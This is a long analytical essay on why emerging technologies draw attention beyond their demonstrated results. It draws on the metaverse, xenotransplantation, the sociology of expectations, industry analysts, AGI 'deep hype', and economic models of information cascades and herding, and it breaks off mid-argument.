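# Why emerging technologies attract more attention than their results justify

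## What counts as hype

Hype is a surge of attention and expectation around a technology, driven by promises that go beyond what anyone has shown it can do. Scholars have applied the word to fields including stem cells, genomics, nanotechnology, quantum computing and artificial intelligence. The sociologists, philosophers and business researchers who study hype disagree about whether it is a fault in how people talk about technology or an ordinary part of how new technologies get built.

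A recent case is the metaverse, a shared virtual world where people would work, shop and meet, often through a headset. On 28 October 2021 Mark Zuckerberg renamed Facebook as Meta. According to Outlook Respawn, he hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade and carry hundreds of billions of dollars in digital commerce. In February 2022 the research and advisory company Gartner (2022) predicted that by 2026 a quarter of all people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse. The World Economic Forum repeated the prediction a month later in *We could be spending an hour a day in the metaverse* (2022).

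Horizon Worlds, Meta's own virtual world, never had more than a couple of hundred thousand monthly users, according to a CNBC figure cited by Outlook Respawn, or roughly one for every five thousand people in Zuckerberg's billion. Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and virtual worlds, lost $19.1 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $2.2 billion, Storyboard18 reported, and Fortune (2025) put its losses since the start of 2021 at more than $70 billion. In early 2026 Meta announced that it would remove Horizon Worlds from its headsets by 15 June and keep it only on phones, according to Outlook Business' *Why Is Meta Shutting 'Horizon Worlds VR'*. Meta reversed the decision within days, according to DesignRush's *Meta Reverses Horizon Worlds VR Shutdown Days After Announcing It*.

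The gap looks enormous, but it is hard to measure. Gartner defined the metaverse as a shared virtual space "accessible through any type of device", according to Campus Technology's *By 2026, 1 in 4 People Will Spend at Least 1 Hour* (2022), so counting hours in online phone games will give a far larger number than counting visits to Horizon Worlds. Gartner also described adoption as "nascent and fragmented". ACM's *In 2026, 30% of organizations will have products and services ready* includes that caution, but the World Economic Forum's headline omits it. Zuckerberg's prediction can't be fully judged yet, because the decade he gave it runs until 2031.

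### Attention, expectations and results

Attention is the press coverage, web searches, money and policymakers' time that a technology receives. An expectation is a public statement about what the technology will do, which others use when they decide how to act. A demonstrated result is something the technology has done under stated conditions. In Meta's case, the headlines and the billions of dollars are attention, the billion people and the daily hour are expectations, and the monthly user count is a result.

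Attention is the easiest of these to count. Researchers plot newspaper articles, social media posts, citations or patent applications over time, as Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon explain in *Technology hypes*, their introduction to a 2023 journal issue on the subject. But these counts measure different things. A newspaper article costs little and may follow a press release, whereas a patent application means somebody paid to protect a particular invention, so a rise in applications can reflect progress as much as excitement. Money is similarly ambiguous, because a grant for a pilot study and the construction of a factory both count as spending.

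Expectations are harder to measure because most are vague. Forecasts with a number and a date, like Gartner's, are among the clearest. For the rest, researchers analyse the language of documents or interview people in the field. Interviews can reveal when people's public statements differ from their beliefs. Bareis and colleagues point to scientists who dismiss a vision among their peers but still use it to win funding or legitimacy from politicians. Counting optimistic statements in policy papers would not reveal this difference.

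Results come from experiments, trials and records of use, and they are of two kinds: what a system can do in a test and what it changes in use. Testers choose the conditions of a test, so they can hold fixed or leave out things that matter in use, such as the price, the training people need, the faults that appear after a thousand hours, and whether anybody comes back a second time. Results of the first kind include accuracy, speed and a trial's measured outcome, while those of the second include adoption, revenue, hours saved and patients cured. Meta's headsets put people in a shared virtual world, which is a result of the first kind, but the company then struggled to keep them there.

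In 2016 the Washington Post reported that a stem cell experiment had "stunned" researchers at Stanford and helped a stroke patient to walk. The philosopher Kristen Intemann examines the story in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (2020). The study, designed only to test safety, had eighteen patients and no comparison group, so it could not show that the cells had caused anyone's recovery, let alone what the therapy would do for stroke patients in ordinary hospitals. Six of the patients suffered serious adverse events, and the researchers classed one of these events as definitely caused by the treatment. The article mentioned the small number of patients and the purpose of the trial, but a hopeful family would remember the headline.

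### Three definitions

Intemann defines hype as inappropriate exaggeration of the benefits of science or technology, or of the evidence for them. Some exaggeration is unavoidable, since any prediction goes beyond the evidence. It becomes inappropriate when a speaker sacrifices other aims of communication, such as accuracy, trust or relevance to the audience's decisions, for enthusiasm. Whether that has happened depends on value judgements about which aims matter most for the audience and how much evidence is enough, given the harm an error would do. A grant proposal for experts can be more optimistic than a news story for patients.

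Omission can be enough to create hype, even when nobody lies. Most news stories about athletes who had injections of platelet-rich plasma, a preparation made from the patient's own blood, did not claim that the treatment worked for sports injuries, but they left out that there was little evidence it did. Intemann separates hype from fraud of the kind committed at Theranos, the blood-testing company that fabricated claims about what its technology could do. Intemann calls the opposite of hype, the inappropriate exaggeration of risks, alarmism.

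If this definition is right, counting alone cannot detect hype. Several studies have tried to detect it by comparing how often the press mentions a technology's benefits with how often it mentions the risks. Intemann's counterexample is a study of North American coverage of CRISPR, a method of editing genes. About 61% of the articles discussed risks or uncertainties, and the study did not conclude that the press was hyping the technology. Yet 83% of the articles dealt with medicine and health, against 26% with animals and 20% with plants, although agricultural uses were nearer. Many of the worries concerned "designer babies", which were a remote prospect. The coverage could therefore give readers a balanced view of benefits and risks but still seriously mislead them about what was going to happen soon.

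The sociologist of technology Harro van Lente defines hype more loosely, as a surge of attention and expectation carried along by promises. This definition doesn't imply impropriety, so an observer can identify a hype first and ask afterwards whether it did any good. It also allows comparison between technologies. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) compares internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and finds that their patterns of hype varied a lot. How well a field coped with disappointment depended partly on how expectations at different levels interacted. For Bareis and colleagues, the word suggests attention and confidence that rise and then fall, which means nobody can be sure of a hype while it is still rising.

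*After Hype* (Pollock and Williams, 2026) describes hype as an organised practice in which people deliberately raise attention, excitement and expectations by telling stories about the future that nobody can yet verify. Some of them do this for a living, including the firms that rate and rank new technologies. On this view, Gartner participated in the metaverse hype. Its 2022 press release announced in a subheading that "Metaverse Hype" would turn into new business models.

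Whether a case counts as hype depends on the definition. The metaverse plainly qualifies if hype means either a surge of attention driven by promises or the work of organised promoters. If hype means inappropriate exaggeration, the answer depends on what claims the evidence available in early 2022 could support, and user counts from 2026 do not directly show that.

### Distortion or condition of innovation

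Much of the disagreement over whether hype does harm comes from these definitions. Hype is a fault by definition if it means inappropriate exaggeration, but not if it means a surge of attention. In an endorsement of Pollock and Williams's book, van Lente calls hypes "much more than unwanted and disturbing exaggerations". Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, holds that promises are part of research and innovation as well as an aid to them. Galanos, Belsunces Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mapping and Defining Critical Hype Studies*, likewise treat hype as a central force in how people imagine and bring about technological futures.

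A new technology has no record, so its makers can offer only promises until they have the money to produce evidence. *Challenging Reward Structures and Organizational Cultures that Propagate Stem Cell Hyperbole* describes how claims about future benefits help to mobilise scientists and funders in a field where many credible studies go unfunded. It also describes how easily such rhetoric shifts from cautious to exaggerated, which can mislead patients and research participants.

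Hype can cause concrete harm. In 2020 several heads of government praised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19. Intemann traces the enthusiasm to small studies, two of which had fewer than forty patients each. Countries spent heavily buying and testing the drug, people who needed it for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis faced a shortage, and some COVID-19 patients refused to join trials of other treatments. These refusals matter most for the dispute because they show exaggeration about one option taking resources from its rivals. There is weaker evidence for the more familiar charge that hype destroys public trust in science. Master and Resnik (2013) observed in *Hype and Public Trust in Science* that many scholars made this claim about biotechnology although little was known about the effect.

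The fact that promises win support, and later become demands on the people who made them, does not show that those promises had to be exaggerated. To establish that, we would need to know whether honest promises would have won enough support. A more modest pitch might also have raised the money for stem cell research, or the money might have gone to whichever field pitched less modestly. Nobody can rerun history to find out. It is easier to ask whether a given amount of attention was out of proportion to what people had reason to expect.

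### Disproportionate to what?

The obvious way to identify hype is to compare early expectations with how the technology turned out. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers founded in 2002, makes this comparison when it describes early hypes as "often vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes". That description may well be accurate, but using outcomes as the standard means that the answer depends on when one looks. *Phages Make for Jolly Good Stories* reports that expectations of gene therapy once ran far ahead of reality, with help from over-optimistic scientists and uncritical journalists, yet the approach eventually yielded important therapies. The same early enthusiasm looks worse when judged during the years of disappointment than after them.

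Whether a technology was overhyped is better judged by comparing what promoters led people to believe with what the evidence supported at the time than by looking at how the technology turned out. The outcome alone doesn't show whether a failed technology was a bad bet or a good bet that lost. A technology that later succeeds may still have been overhyped, and one that fails may not have been.

Suppose a field has a 5% chance of producing something worth $1 billion and otherwise produces nothing. Its expected value, the worth of each outcome multiplied by its chance and added up, is 0.05 × $1 billion = $50 million. Attention in proportion to $50 million is reasonable, even though on average 19 of 20 such fields will fail. A critic who later calls all 19 overhyped is mistaken, because at the start nobody could tell them from the one that succeeded.

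Now suppose that promotion leads people to believe the chance is 20%. They value the field at 200, an excess of 150 on the evidence they have. The excess is the same even if the field happens to be the one that pays 1,000 and their valuation later looks prudent.

In practice, nobody knows that a field's chance of success is 5%. People have to estimate it from the state of the evidence and the record of comparable fields, and a short record is weak evidence. If twenty independent fields each have a 5% chance, all twenty will fail about 36% of the time, so twenty failures don't count much against an estimate of 5%. They count heavily against an estimate of 20%, since all twenty would then fail only about 1% of the time. Outcomes can therefore test a claimed chance across many fields, provided that nobody picked the fields because they failed, but they can barely test it for a single field.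 Gartner's headline gave a quarter of humanity and a date but no probability, so readers had to guess the chance themselves.

### The value of waiting

A field can deserve attention without deserving full investment. Suppose the same field, with its true chance of 5%, costs 100 to develop and returns 1,000 if it works. An investor who commits the 100 at once gets back 50 on average and so loses 50. If a trial costing 10 would reveal whether the field is going to work, the investor can pay for the trial first and commit the 100 only if it succeeds. The investor then has a 5% chance of making 1,000 − 100 = 900, which is worth 45 on average, or 35 after the cost of the trial.

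| | At the true chance of 5% | At the believed chance of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the field | 50 | 200 |
| Commit 100 at once | −50 | +100 |
| Trial for 10, then commit 100 only if it succeeds | +35 | +170 |

The example overstates the trial's value by assuming it is never wrong. If the trial wrongly passed one in ten of the fields that were going to fail, the investor would lose a further 9.5 on average, and the gain would shrink to 25.5, still much better than a loss of 50. So early attention, such as a pilot study, a small grant or a journalist's visit to the laboratory, can make sense for a field in which a full investment would be foolish.

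The right-hand column shows that even an investor who believes the exaggerated chance of 20% does better to run the trial first, so inflated odds alone do not explain a rush to commit. Urgency can explain it. Bareis and colleagues consider it distinctive of hypers to stress what followers would lose by missing out and to urge them to act instantly. In the example, the investor who believes in the 20% will skip the trial once convinced that the delay would cut the prize from 1,000 to below 650, perhaps because a competitor would get there first. At the true chance of 5%, a trial followed by a prize of 650 would still gain 17.5 on average, while immediate commitment would lose 50. If the delay would not in fact reduce the prize, the investor has given up an average gain of 35 for an average loss of 50.

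## How promises win support before results exist

People who decide whether to back a new technology often have little to go on except what its makers say it will do. Since the early 1990s, a group of mostly European scholars has studied how such statements affect those who hear them, in a field they call the sociology of expectations. They do not try to predict which technologies will work. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes the approach as looking at the future instead of into it. Because forecasts are made in the present, researchers can find out who made them, who believed them and what the believers then did with their money.

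In *Promising technology* (1993), a doctoral thesis that is one of the field's founding works, Van Lente argued that people turn promises into requirements, so that what a technology might do becomes what its developers have to do. Van Lente traced this in a single research project at the chemicals company AKZO, in the rise of membrane technology as a field, and in the worldwide race for high-definition television. At AKZO, the expectations shaped the research agenda and protected the project.

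### From promise to requirement

Borup and Konrad describe this promise-requirement cycle in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (2004). A promise starts as a vague picture of a possible world. If it attracts support, people work out more specific functions that the technology should perform. These functions define a protected space, a period of funding and tolerance in which a field may work without yet showing results. Supporters later compare what the field has produced with what they asked for, and those who made the promise strengthen, narrow or drop it before the next round. The gap between promise and performance may shrink over several rounds, though it doesn't always.

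Xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients, went through roughly the whole cycle in Britain. Brown and Michael interviewed researchers, surgeons and policymakers about it and held discussion groups with the public. The general promise was a plentiful supply of organs. The idea had been in disrepute until new gene transfer methods offered a way to give animal tissue some of the markings of the human immune system, so that a patient's body might accept it.

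A drug company then put in a lot of money, and kidney patients' associations pushed hard for the research. One researcher thought an obvious motive for the company was the market for the immunosuppressive drugs that transplant patients would need. The research gained legal permission as well as funding. Brown, in *Hope Against Hype* (2003), reports that the primate experiments were among the most severe that British law allowed, and that optimistic claims about future patients helped to justify them.

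The promise then became a list of goals. Researchers had to overcome hyperacute rejection, the very rapid attack that a recipient's immune system makes on a foreign organ, and one leading company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. When the field was assessed, it was clear that the list had left out some of the obstacles. A commercial researcher recalled that people had expected animal organs to behave much like human ones once hyperacute rejection was overcome, but there were further immune barriers. Patients' groups lowered their hopes, and researchers put some of the techniques to more modest use in basic research.

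Borup and Konrad observe that expectations can grow again after a collapse, as these did, sometimes with almost the same content. In January 2022 surgeons in Baltimore put a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient, about 26 years after the date the British company had in mind.

Van Lente also explains why support can vanish abruptly, and Brown applies the explanation to this case. As doubts grow, a technology's advocates need to make more positive claims to keep their backers, because admitting the trouble could cost them the money they need to fix it. Eventually they can't keep this up. The drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from the British firm Imutran almost overnight, just as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed. The timing fits the explanation, but a sponsor might leave over concealed bad results even if the original promises had been modest.

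### Joining because others have joined

People also use shared expectations to judge which jobs will need doing. One regulator told Brown and Michael that the British body overseeing xenotransplantation had a transplant surgeon but no neurologists or neurosurgeons, because everybody had been thinking about whole organs. Another possible use was treating brain disease with animal cells. The focus on organs had influenced who sat on the committee before anyone knew which use, if any, would work.

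Whether it makes sense for a firm to invest in a new technology can depend on how likely other firms are to invest too. Suppose a firm can spend 10 on developing one component and will earn 50 if the technology works and enough other firms develop the remaining parts. The firm puts the chance that the technology works at 50% and the chance that enough others join at 30%. Its expected earnings are 0.5 × 0.3 × 50 = 7.5, which is less than the 10 it would spend, so it stays out.

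Then a ministry announces a national programme, and the firm's estimate of the chance that others will join rises to 60%. Its expected earnings rise to 15, so it goes ahead, although nobody has learned anything new about whether the technology works. If the other firms reason the same way, they will join too, partly because each expected the others to.

This works only for the part of the forecast about what other people will do. If the real chance that the technology works is 10%, the component, which costs 10, will earn only 5 on average even if everyone joins. A ministry's announcement can draw firms into xenotransplantation, but it has no effect on a patient's immune system. More researchers may find a way around the problem, which is the best argument for recruiting them. None of this requires people to copy others they think are better informed, though such copying can also draw a crowd.

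Borup and Konrad suggest that in some areas of cleaner technology, governments produce expectations and try to recruit engineers, while elsewhere engineers and scientists try to recruit governments. Many of these expectations never appear in an official forecast. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations*, a later review of the field, describes technological development as saturated with both formal and informal anticipation.

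A broad name makes it easier to recruit researchers to a field. Borup and Konrad call nanotechnology an umbrella term because it gathered existing work in materials physics, chemistry, biochemistry and other fields under one promise. A chemist could join without changing experiments. Each new member made the field look larger, which made it easier for a ministry to justify funding, and the funding gave other chemists a reason to adopt the name. A rise in the number of "nanotechnology" projects may therefore consist partly of old projects with new titles, and anyone who measures progress by counting them will overestimate how much has changed.

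The name also has drawbacks for the scientists who work under it. Borup and Konrad found tension within nanotechnology and criticism of the label, which some scientists felt limited their work as well as enabling it. A researcher with a modest, workable method for coating surfaces has to share a reputation with whoever makes the grandest claims under the same name.

### Certainty at a distance

Supporters won over by promises they can't check may end up more confident than the people doing the work. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described such a pattern, which he called the certainty trough, in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. People who produce the knowledge are uncertain because they have seen how much can go wrong in the laboratory. Outsiders who favour a rival technology, or who object on moral, economic or political grounds, are also uncertain. People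 who use the knowledge without producing it have the fewest doubts. They are the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, which gives the trough its name.

Brown and Michael found signs of the trough in their interviews. Most interviewees remembered when confidence in xenotransplantation was much more widespread, and they disagreed about whether confidence in stem cells would also fall. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute, where much of the interest in cloning began, expected stem cells to hit the same "brick walls" and blamed the pressure to raise money. A kidney surgeon expected fewer obstacles, arguing that using human cells was not unnatural in the way that putting a pig's kidney into a person was. Brown and Michael attribute the difference partly to how close each speaker was to the primary research.

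A handful of interviews is weak evidence for that conclusion. The surgeon had done immunological work on xenotransplantation, yet first-hand experience of that disappointment had not made the surgeon much more cautious about the next technology. Selection could also explain why backers are confident. People who looked at a field and doubted it mostly didn't fund it, so a survey of its funders would find believers even if they were fully informed about the laboratory results.

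Scientists themselves often make the boldest public claims, which seems to be a serious problem for the theory. Brown and Michael reply that the same scientist can have doubts as a researcher but speak confidently as an entrepreneur using the research to attract investment.

Brown gives an example of a company expressing the two attitudes in one document. In January 2000, PE Corporation, the parent of the gene-sequencing business Celera Genomics, issued a press release with a legal notice beneath the main story. The notice listed risks that included the uncertain value of some of Celera's data and the fact that there was "no precedent for Celera Genomics' business plan".

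The reply about two roles is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. If every confident scientist counts as an entrepreneur and every doubting one as a researcher, no scientist's confidence can contradict the theory. A fair test would define the roles beforehand, for instance by comparing what the same people write in funding applications with what they say in an anonymous survey.

Incentives could produce much of the gap between attention and results. Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs can gain immediately from a rising share price, whereas the harm from a failed promise usually comes later and falls on investors, patients and public policy. Brown reports that people with Parkinson's disease in a discussion group described hearing about breakthroughs that then disappeared. One suggested keeping discoveries out of the general press until they were within 12 to 18 months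 of public use.

### Stories in place of odds

The firm in the example above had percentages to multiply, but with a radically new technology there may be no record of similar cases from which to estimate them. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risk, where the odds are known.

The economic sociologist Jens Beckert argues in *Imagined Futures* (2016) that investors who must decide before results exist rely on fictional expectations, which are accounts of the future that people act on although nobody can yet check them. These accounts need not be false. In *Transcending History's Heavy Hand*, Beckert and Ergen apply the same approach to consumption, investment and innovation. They argue that how people collectively form expectations helps explain core features of capitalism.

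One argument is that the most radical innovations tend to bring the highest profits and the fastest growth, but their prospects are generally the hardest to calculate. Investors who insisted on calculating would avoid these innovations, so something else has to persuade investors. A believable story about the future can do that.

I find the premises here easier to accept than the further step some people take from them, that innovation therefore needs hype.

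A vivid story can include the fact that the odds are poor. Beckert's argument also does not explain why one story wins more support than another, since a rival technology could have one too.

A technology may attract more attention partly because people can easily picture it. Pollock and Williams point to factory automation in the 1980s, when industrial robots dominated public and policy discussion. Programmable logic controllers, the small computers in grey boxes that run production-line machinery, received far less attention, although their effects were arguably greater.

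In 1967, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people often begin ambitious projects because they underestimate the difficulties, and once committed they discover an ingenuity they did not know they had. An accurate forecast would have stopped them from starting. If he is right, some successes depend on inflated promises. But judging whether overconfidence does more good than harm would also require counting the projects in which people underestimated the difficulties and never found a way to overcome them.

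### The business of judging promises

Companies that buy technology face a similar problem to investors, and many pay for help with it. Industry analysts rate and compare technology suppliers, mainly for potential buyers. Pollock and Williams count more than 1,000 analyst firms in a market worth about $10 billion, with Gartner, Forrester and IDC holding over half of that market. Analysts' products include rankings, labels such as "Cool Vendor" and Gartner's hype cycle. Suppliers have responded by hiring analyst relations specialists, who coach them on how to present themselves. By one estimate, there are around 10,000 of these specialists worldwide.

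Pollock and Williams illustrate the business with Juvo, a company that Steve Polsky launched in 2014. Juvo planned to use people's prepaid phone top-up records to give them a financial identity, so that those with little access to banks could get financial services. It projected that this could add $250 billion to global GDP. The analysts had trouble classifying Juvo because it could have been a credit-scoring company, a provider of financial infrastructure or a mobile analytics firm.

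Juvo and the analyst relations experts it hired created a new category, "Financial Identity as a Service". Analysts endorsed it, an article in Forbes soon followed, and large companies including Mastercard began to help build the market. In this account, the new category changed how outsiders understood the company before its capabilities had changed much.

The coaching can make promises sound more modest. Pollock and Williams collected advice that warns suppliers against phrases such as "game changer" and "we have no competitors", because experienced analysts take them as a bad sign. Analysts also ask for evidence and look for customers who have used the product. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, the ninth chapter of their book, calls the outcome "tamed" hype, as opposed to the "wild" hype that charismatic entrepreneurs spread without much scrutiny. But learning which words to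 avoid makes a supplier more persuasive without necessarily making its forecasts more accurate.

The evidence for all this comes from more than a decade of interviews and fieldwork. Pollock and Williams sat in on the meetings where suppliers brief analysts, and on the preparations and the discussions afterwards. Watching these meetings can show what analysts object to and how a company changes its story in response. It also avoids a weakness of interviews about the past, that people tend to adjust their old expectations to fit what happened. For example, the kidney surgeon who told Brown and Michael about early overconfidence in xenotransplantation admitted to "being wise after the event".

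Fieldwork is much less able to show what would have happened otherwise. Mastercard might have become interested in Juvo without the new category, and the analysts may have endorsed a company that was already doing well. Pollock and Williams also gained access through a professional body for analyst relations, whose members have an interest in believing that analyst relations matter. The ninth chapter suggests that organisations increasingly use hype to make decisions instead of trying to ignore it, but adds that the extent of this shift "remains to be demonstrated empirically".

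### Promises too distant to test

Analysts can't ask for a satisfied customer, as they can with Juvo, when a technology does not exist yet and has no agreed date of arrival. Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves examines one such technology, artificial general intelligence (AGI), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). AGI usually means a system that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Belsunces Gonçalves uses "deep hype" to mean long-lasting overpromising that relies on fictions about a future technology to make it seem desirable and urgent.

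Distant promises weaken the part of the promise-requirement cycle in which supporters check what they have received. Without an agreed definition or deadline, supporters cannot identify a year in which the promise failed. A large prize can also help win support. Multiplying the prize by ten raises the expected value as much as multiplying the chance of success by ten, and critics will find it harder to dispute the value of something that nobody has seen.

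Long-lasting attention does not prove that a promise is hype, however. Companies that pursue AGI release systems along the way that anyone can test. When those systems improve quickly, it is reasonable to think AGI is more likely to be achieved. How much more likely depends on whether the tests measure abilities that AGI requires.

Critics may help to keep such promises in circulation. In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel accused many critics of "criti-hype", which means accepting promoters' claims about what a technology can do and merely presenting the benefits as dangers. Critics who warn that a company's software will control voters' minds advertise the software's power as effectively as the company could. Brown had noticed something similar in biotechnology, where extravagant hopes and fears inflated each other.

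The charge applies only to critics who take the claimed ability for granted. The Roslin researcher who expected stem cells to disappoint was disputing the ability itself, and Brown and Michael argue that such sceptical statements can slow a field down by discouraging potential allies. A warning that makes a technology sound powerful can still be right, because some technologies are powerful.

Promoters and critics of this sort both argue about whether the claims are accurate. Another objection to hype is that it concentrates power, whether or not its claims turn out to be true. On this view, a promise that comes true could do as much harm as one that fails, if it leads governments and investors to give a few companies control of a technology. Correcting exaggerated claims would not solve that problem. But accuracy still seems relevant, because a government that grants a company money or freedom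 from regulation because of a false promise might have refused if it had known the promise was false.

### What would count against the theory

The sociology of expectations can explain both success and failure with suspicious ease. Researchers can attribute a field's success to promises that brought in the necessary allies, and its collapse to promises that raised hopes too high. Brown and Michael identify a related circularity in the story of early optimism followed by disappointment. People treat high hopes as a sign that a technology is young, then cite its youth to explain the high hopes. Avoiding this circularity requires a measure of age that doesn't depend on enthusiasm, such as the years since the first grant or the number of laboratories at work.

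Researchers tend to study promises that attracted a lot of support, and such cases cannot show how often equally bold promises attracted none. A better test would compare proposals that have similar evidence behind them but differ in ambition. If the bolder ones were no more likely to win funding, that would seriously weaken the claim that promises win support. Borup, Brown and colleagues, in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006), describe strong expectations as "necessary to get a hearing", so it would be evidence against their claim if modest proposals regularly got one.

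The claim that promises turn into requirements is a separate one, and it would be wrong if funders routinely renewed their support without asking whether a field had delivered what it promised. Some evidence already points that way. Brown and Michael say that entrepreneurs face few limits on what they can promise, because they can move to a new field when the old one disappoints. Van Lente's cycle may therefore bind a project or a company much more tightly than it binds the people who made the promise.

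Researchers could also study the effect of analysts' ratings by comparing suppliers that narrowly received a favourable label with similar ones that narrowly missed it. If both groups went on to win the same amount of investment and the same number of customers, the label itself would have had little effect.

A simpler alternative to this theory is that support follows results. In xenotransplantation, the excitement came soon after real advances in gene transfer, so the promise had some basis in results. To show that the promise itself won some of the support, researchers would have to establish how much support those advances justified at the time and how much the field received beyond that.

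## How careful people can jointly expect too much

Economists have models in which nobody exaggerates and everybody reasons well, yet a crowd still backs a worthless technology or pays a share price that later collapses. A crowd's disappointment therefore doesn't prove that somebody misled it, though people often assume it does.

### Copying people who may know more

A hospital manager considering a new scanner can learn something if two other hospitals have bought one, because their managers may have seen a trial result or talked to a good engineer. But if the second manager was only copying the first, the two purchases provide little more information than one.

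In an information cascade, people copy the decisions of those before them and ignore what they themselves know. The best-known model comes from Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In it, people decide one after another whether to adopt a technology that costs ½ and is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. Each person has a private signal, such as the result of a small trial, and sees earlier people's decisions but not their signals. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

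Suppose each person's signal is right 60% of the time and the technology is worthless. The first person follows their signal. The second can work out the first person's signal from that choice, and makes the same choice if their own signal agrees. If the two signals disagree, they cancel out and the second person flips a coin.

| Signals of the first two people | Chance | Both adopt | They split | Both reject |
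|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, good | 0.16 | 0.16 | – | – |
| Good, bad | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 | – |
| Bad, good | 0.24 | – | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Bad, bad | 0.36 | – | – | 0.36 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

A third person might see two adoptions but have a bad signal. Two adoptions happen 48% of the time if the technology is good and 28% of the time if it is worthless. A bad signal has a 40% chance if the technology is good and a 60% chance if it is worthless. So the chance that it is good is 0.48 × 0.4 ÷ (0.48 × 0.4 + 0.28 × 0.6), or 53%. That is just enough to justify adopting, so the third person ignores the signal and adopts.

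The fourth person realises that the third would have adopted anyway, so they learn nothing from that adoption and face the same choice, as does everyone after them. If the first two people choose differently, the third starts afresh, and the process repeats until a pair agrees. The chance that a worthless technology ends in a cascade of adoption is therefore 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.48), or about 37%.

A cascade needs very few people to start. After ten decisions, the chance that none has begun is less than one in a thousand. If 101 people had pooled their signals and followed the majority, they would have been wrong only about 2% of the time. More accurate signals help, but at 75% accuracy the crowd still adopts a worthless technology 19% of the time.

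A respected leader can make the crowd slightly less accurate. If everyone else knows that the first person's signal is right 61% of the time and their own only 60%, they will all copy the first person immediately, and the crowd will be wrong 39% of the time.

People in a cascade are not very confident. In the example, a follower with a bad signal puts the chance of success at 53%, and one with a good signal at 72%, whether two people or two million have already adopted. An outsider exaggerates the chance of success by counting the adopters and treating each one as independent evidence.

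In this model, a good technology ends in a cascade of rejection 37% of the time, just as often as a bad one ends in a cascade of adoption. Copying therefore makes large mistakes common in both directions, but it does not by itself make people too optimistic on average. We hear more often about the useless scanner that every hospital bought than about the excellent one that nobody bought.

A cascade rests on little information, so a small amount of new information can end it. In the example, one public test result, no more reliable than a single person's signal, would make people consult their own signals again. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest a possible case, the introduction of hybrid corn to 84 growers in a New Mexico village. The corn yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of growers using it rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, but fell to 3% by 1949 because the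 villagers had decided that it tasted worse. The collapse fits the model, but we would also expect it if each household had tried the corn and disliked it.

One can tell a cascade from other kinds of conformity by what happens as the crowd grows. When firms join a technology that will be profitable only if others make the remaining parts, each new firm gives the rest a stronger reason to stay. In a cascade, new members add no information, so public evidence should change the minds of thousands as easily as it would change the minds of three. The model would be less credible if late adopters' choices still varied with their private information, or if large crowds regularly stuck to their choices despite good public evidence that would have persuaded a small crowd.

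The model fits attention better than share prices because writing about a technology doesn't become more expensive as more journalists cover it. Shares do become more expensive as more people buy them, and Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not directly cover bubbles for this reason.

### Being wrong in company

Managers may also ignore useful private information and copy one another to protect their reputations in the labour market, as Scharfstein and Stein (1990) describe in *Herd Behavior and Investment*. In their model, some managers are able and some aren't, and they don't know which they are. Able managers get informative signals and the others get noise. Employers later compare each manager's decision with how the investment turned out.

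Suppose half of managers are able and get signals that are right 70% of the time. The rest get signals that are right 50% of the time, so the average is 60%. A technology has a 55% chance of working, and investing in it earns the owners 60 if it works and loses them 100 if it doesn't. The first manager gets a good signal, which raises the chance to 64.7% and makes the investment worth about 3.5 on average, so the manager invests.

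The second manager gets a bad signal, which cancels out the good one and brings the chance of success back to 55%. Investing would then lose the owners 12 on average, so an owner with the same information would stay out. But the manager wants to look able by making the choice that turns out to be right, and that is still more likely to be investing. Refusing would reveal the bad signal, and 55% of the time it would look like a mistake. The manager therefore invests, and employers who understand the incentive learn nothing from the decision.

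Scharfstein and Stein believed that managers would herd only if able managers tended to make the same mistakes, so that agreeing with a colleague would be a sign of ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers will herd even when their signals are independent, as in the example above, although shared mistakes strengthen the tendency. The theory therefore applies more widely, because researchers no longer have to show that able managers tend to make the same mistakes.

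People may copy others to protect their reputations or because they learn from others' choices. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside because both lead people to make the same choice one after another. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* proposes separating them by comparing stock analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability. Its version of reputational herding theory predicts that winners will copy less afterwards, because they trust their own information more and one bad call will hurt them less. It also predicts that experts will copy more when their information overlaps a lot, which ordinary learning from others would not lead us to expect.

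A simpler test is to have managers decide anonymously or with their own money. If they still copied each other just as much, reputation could not be the reason.

### The best-looking of many fields

Copying is not necessary either. A single honest analyst who compares many fields and picks the best will usually be disappointed.

Suppose ten fields are each worth 100, and an analyst estimates their values with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 30. About two-thirds of the estimates will fall between 70 and 130, and each is as likely to be too low as too high. But the highest will be below 100 only if all ten are, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. On average, the highest of ten estimates is 1.539 standard deviations above the true value, so the field that looks best will seem to be worth 100 + 1.539 × 30, or about 146. With fifty fields, the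 average gap rises to 2.249 standard deviations, and the field that looks best will seem to be worth about 167.

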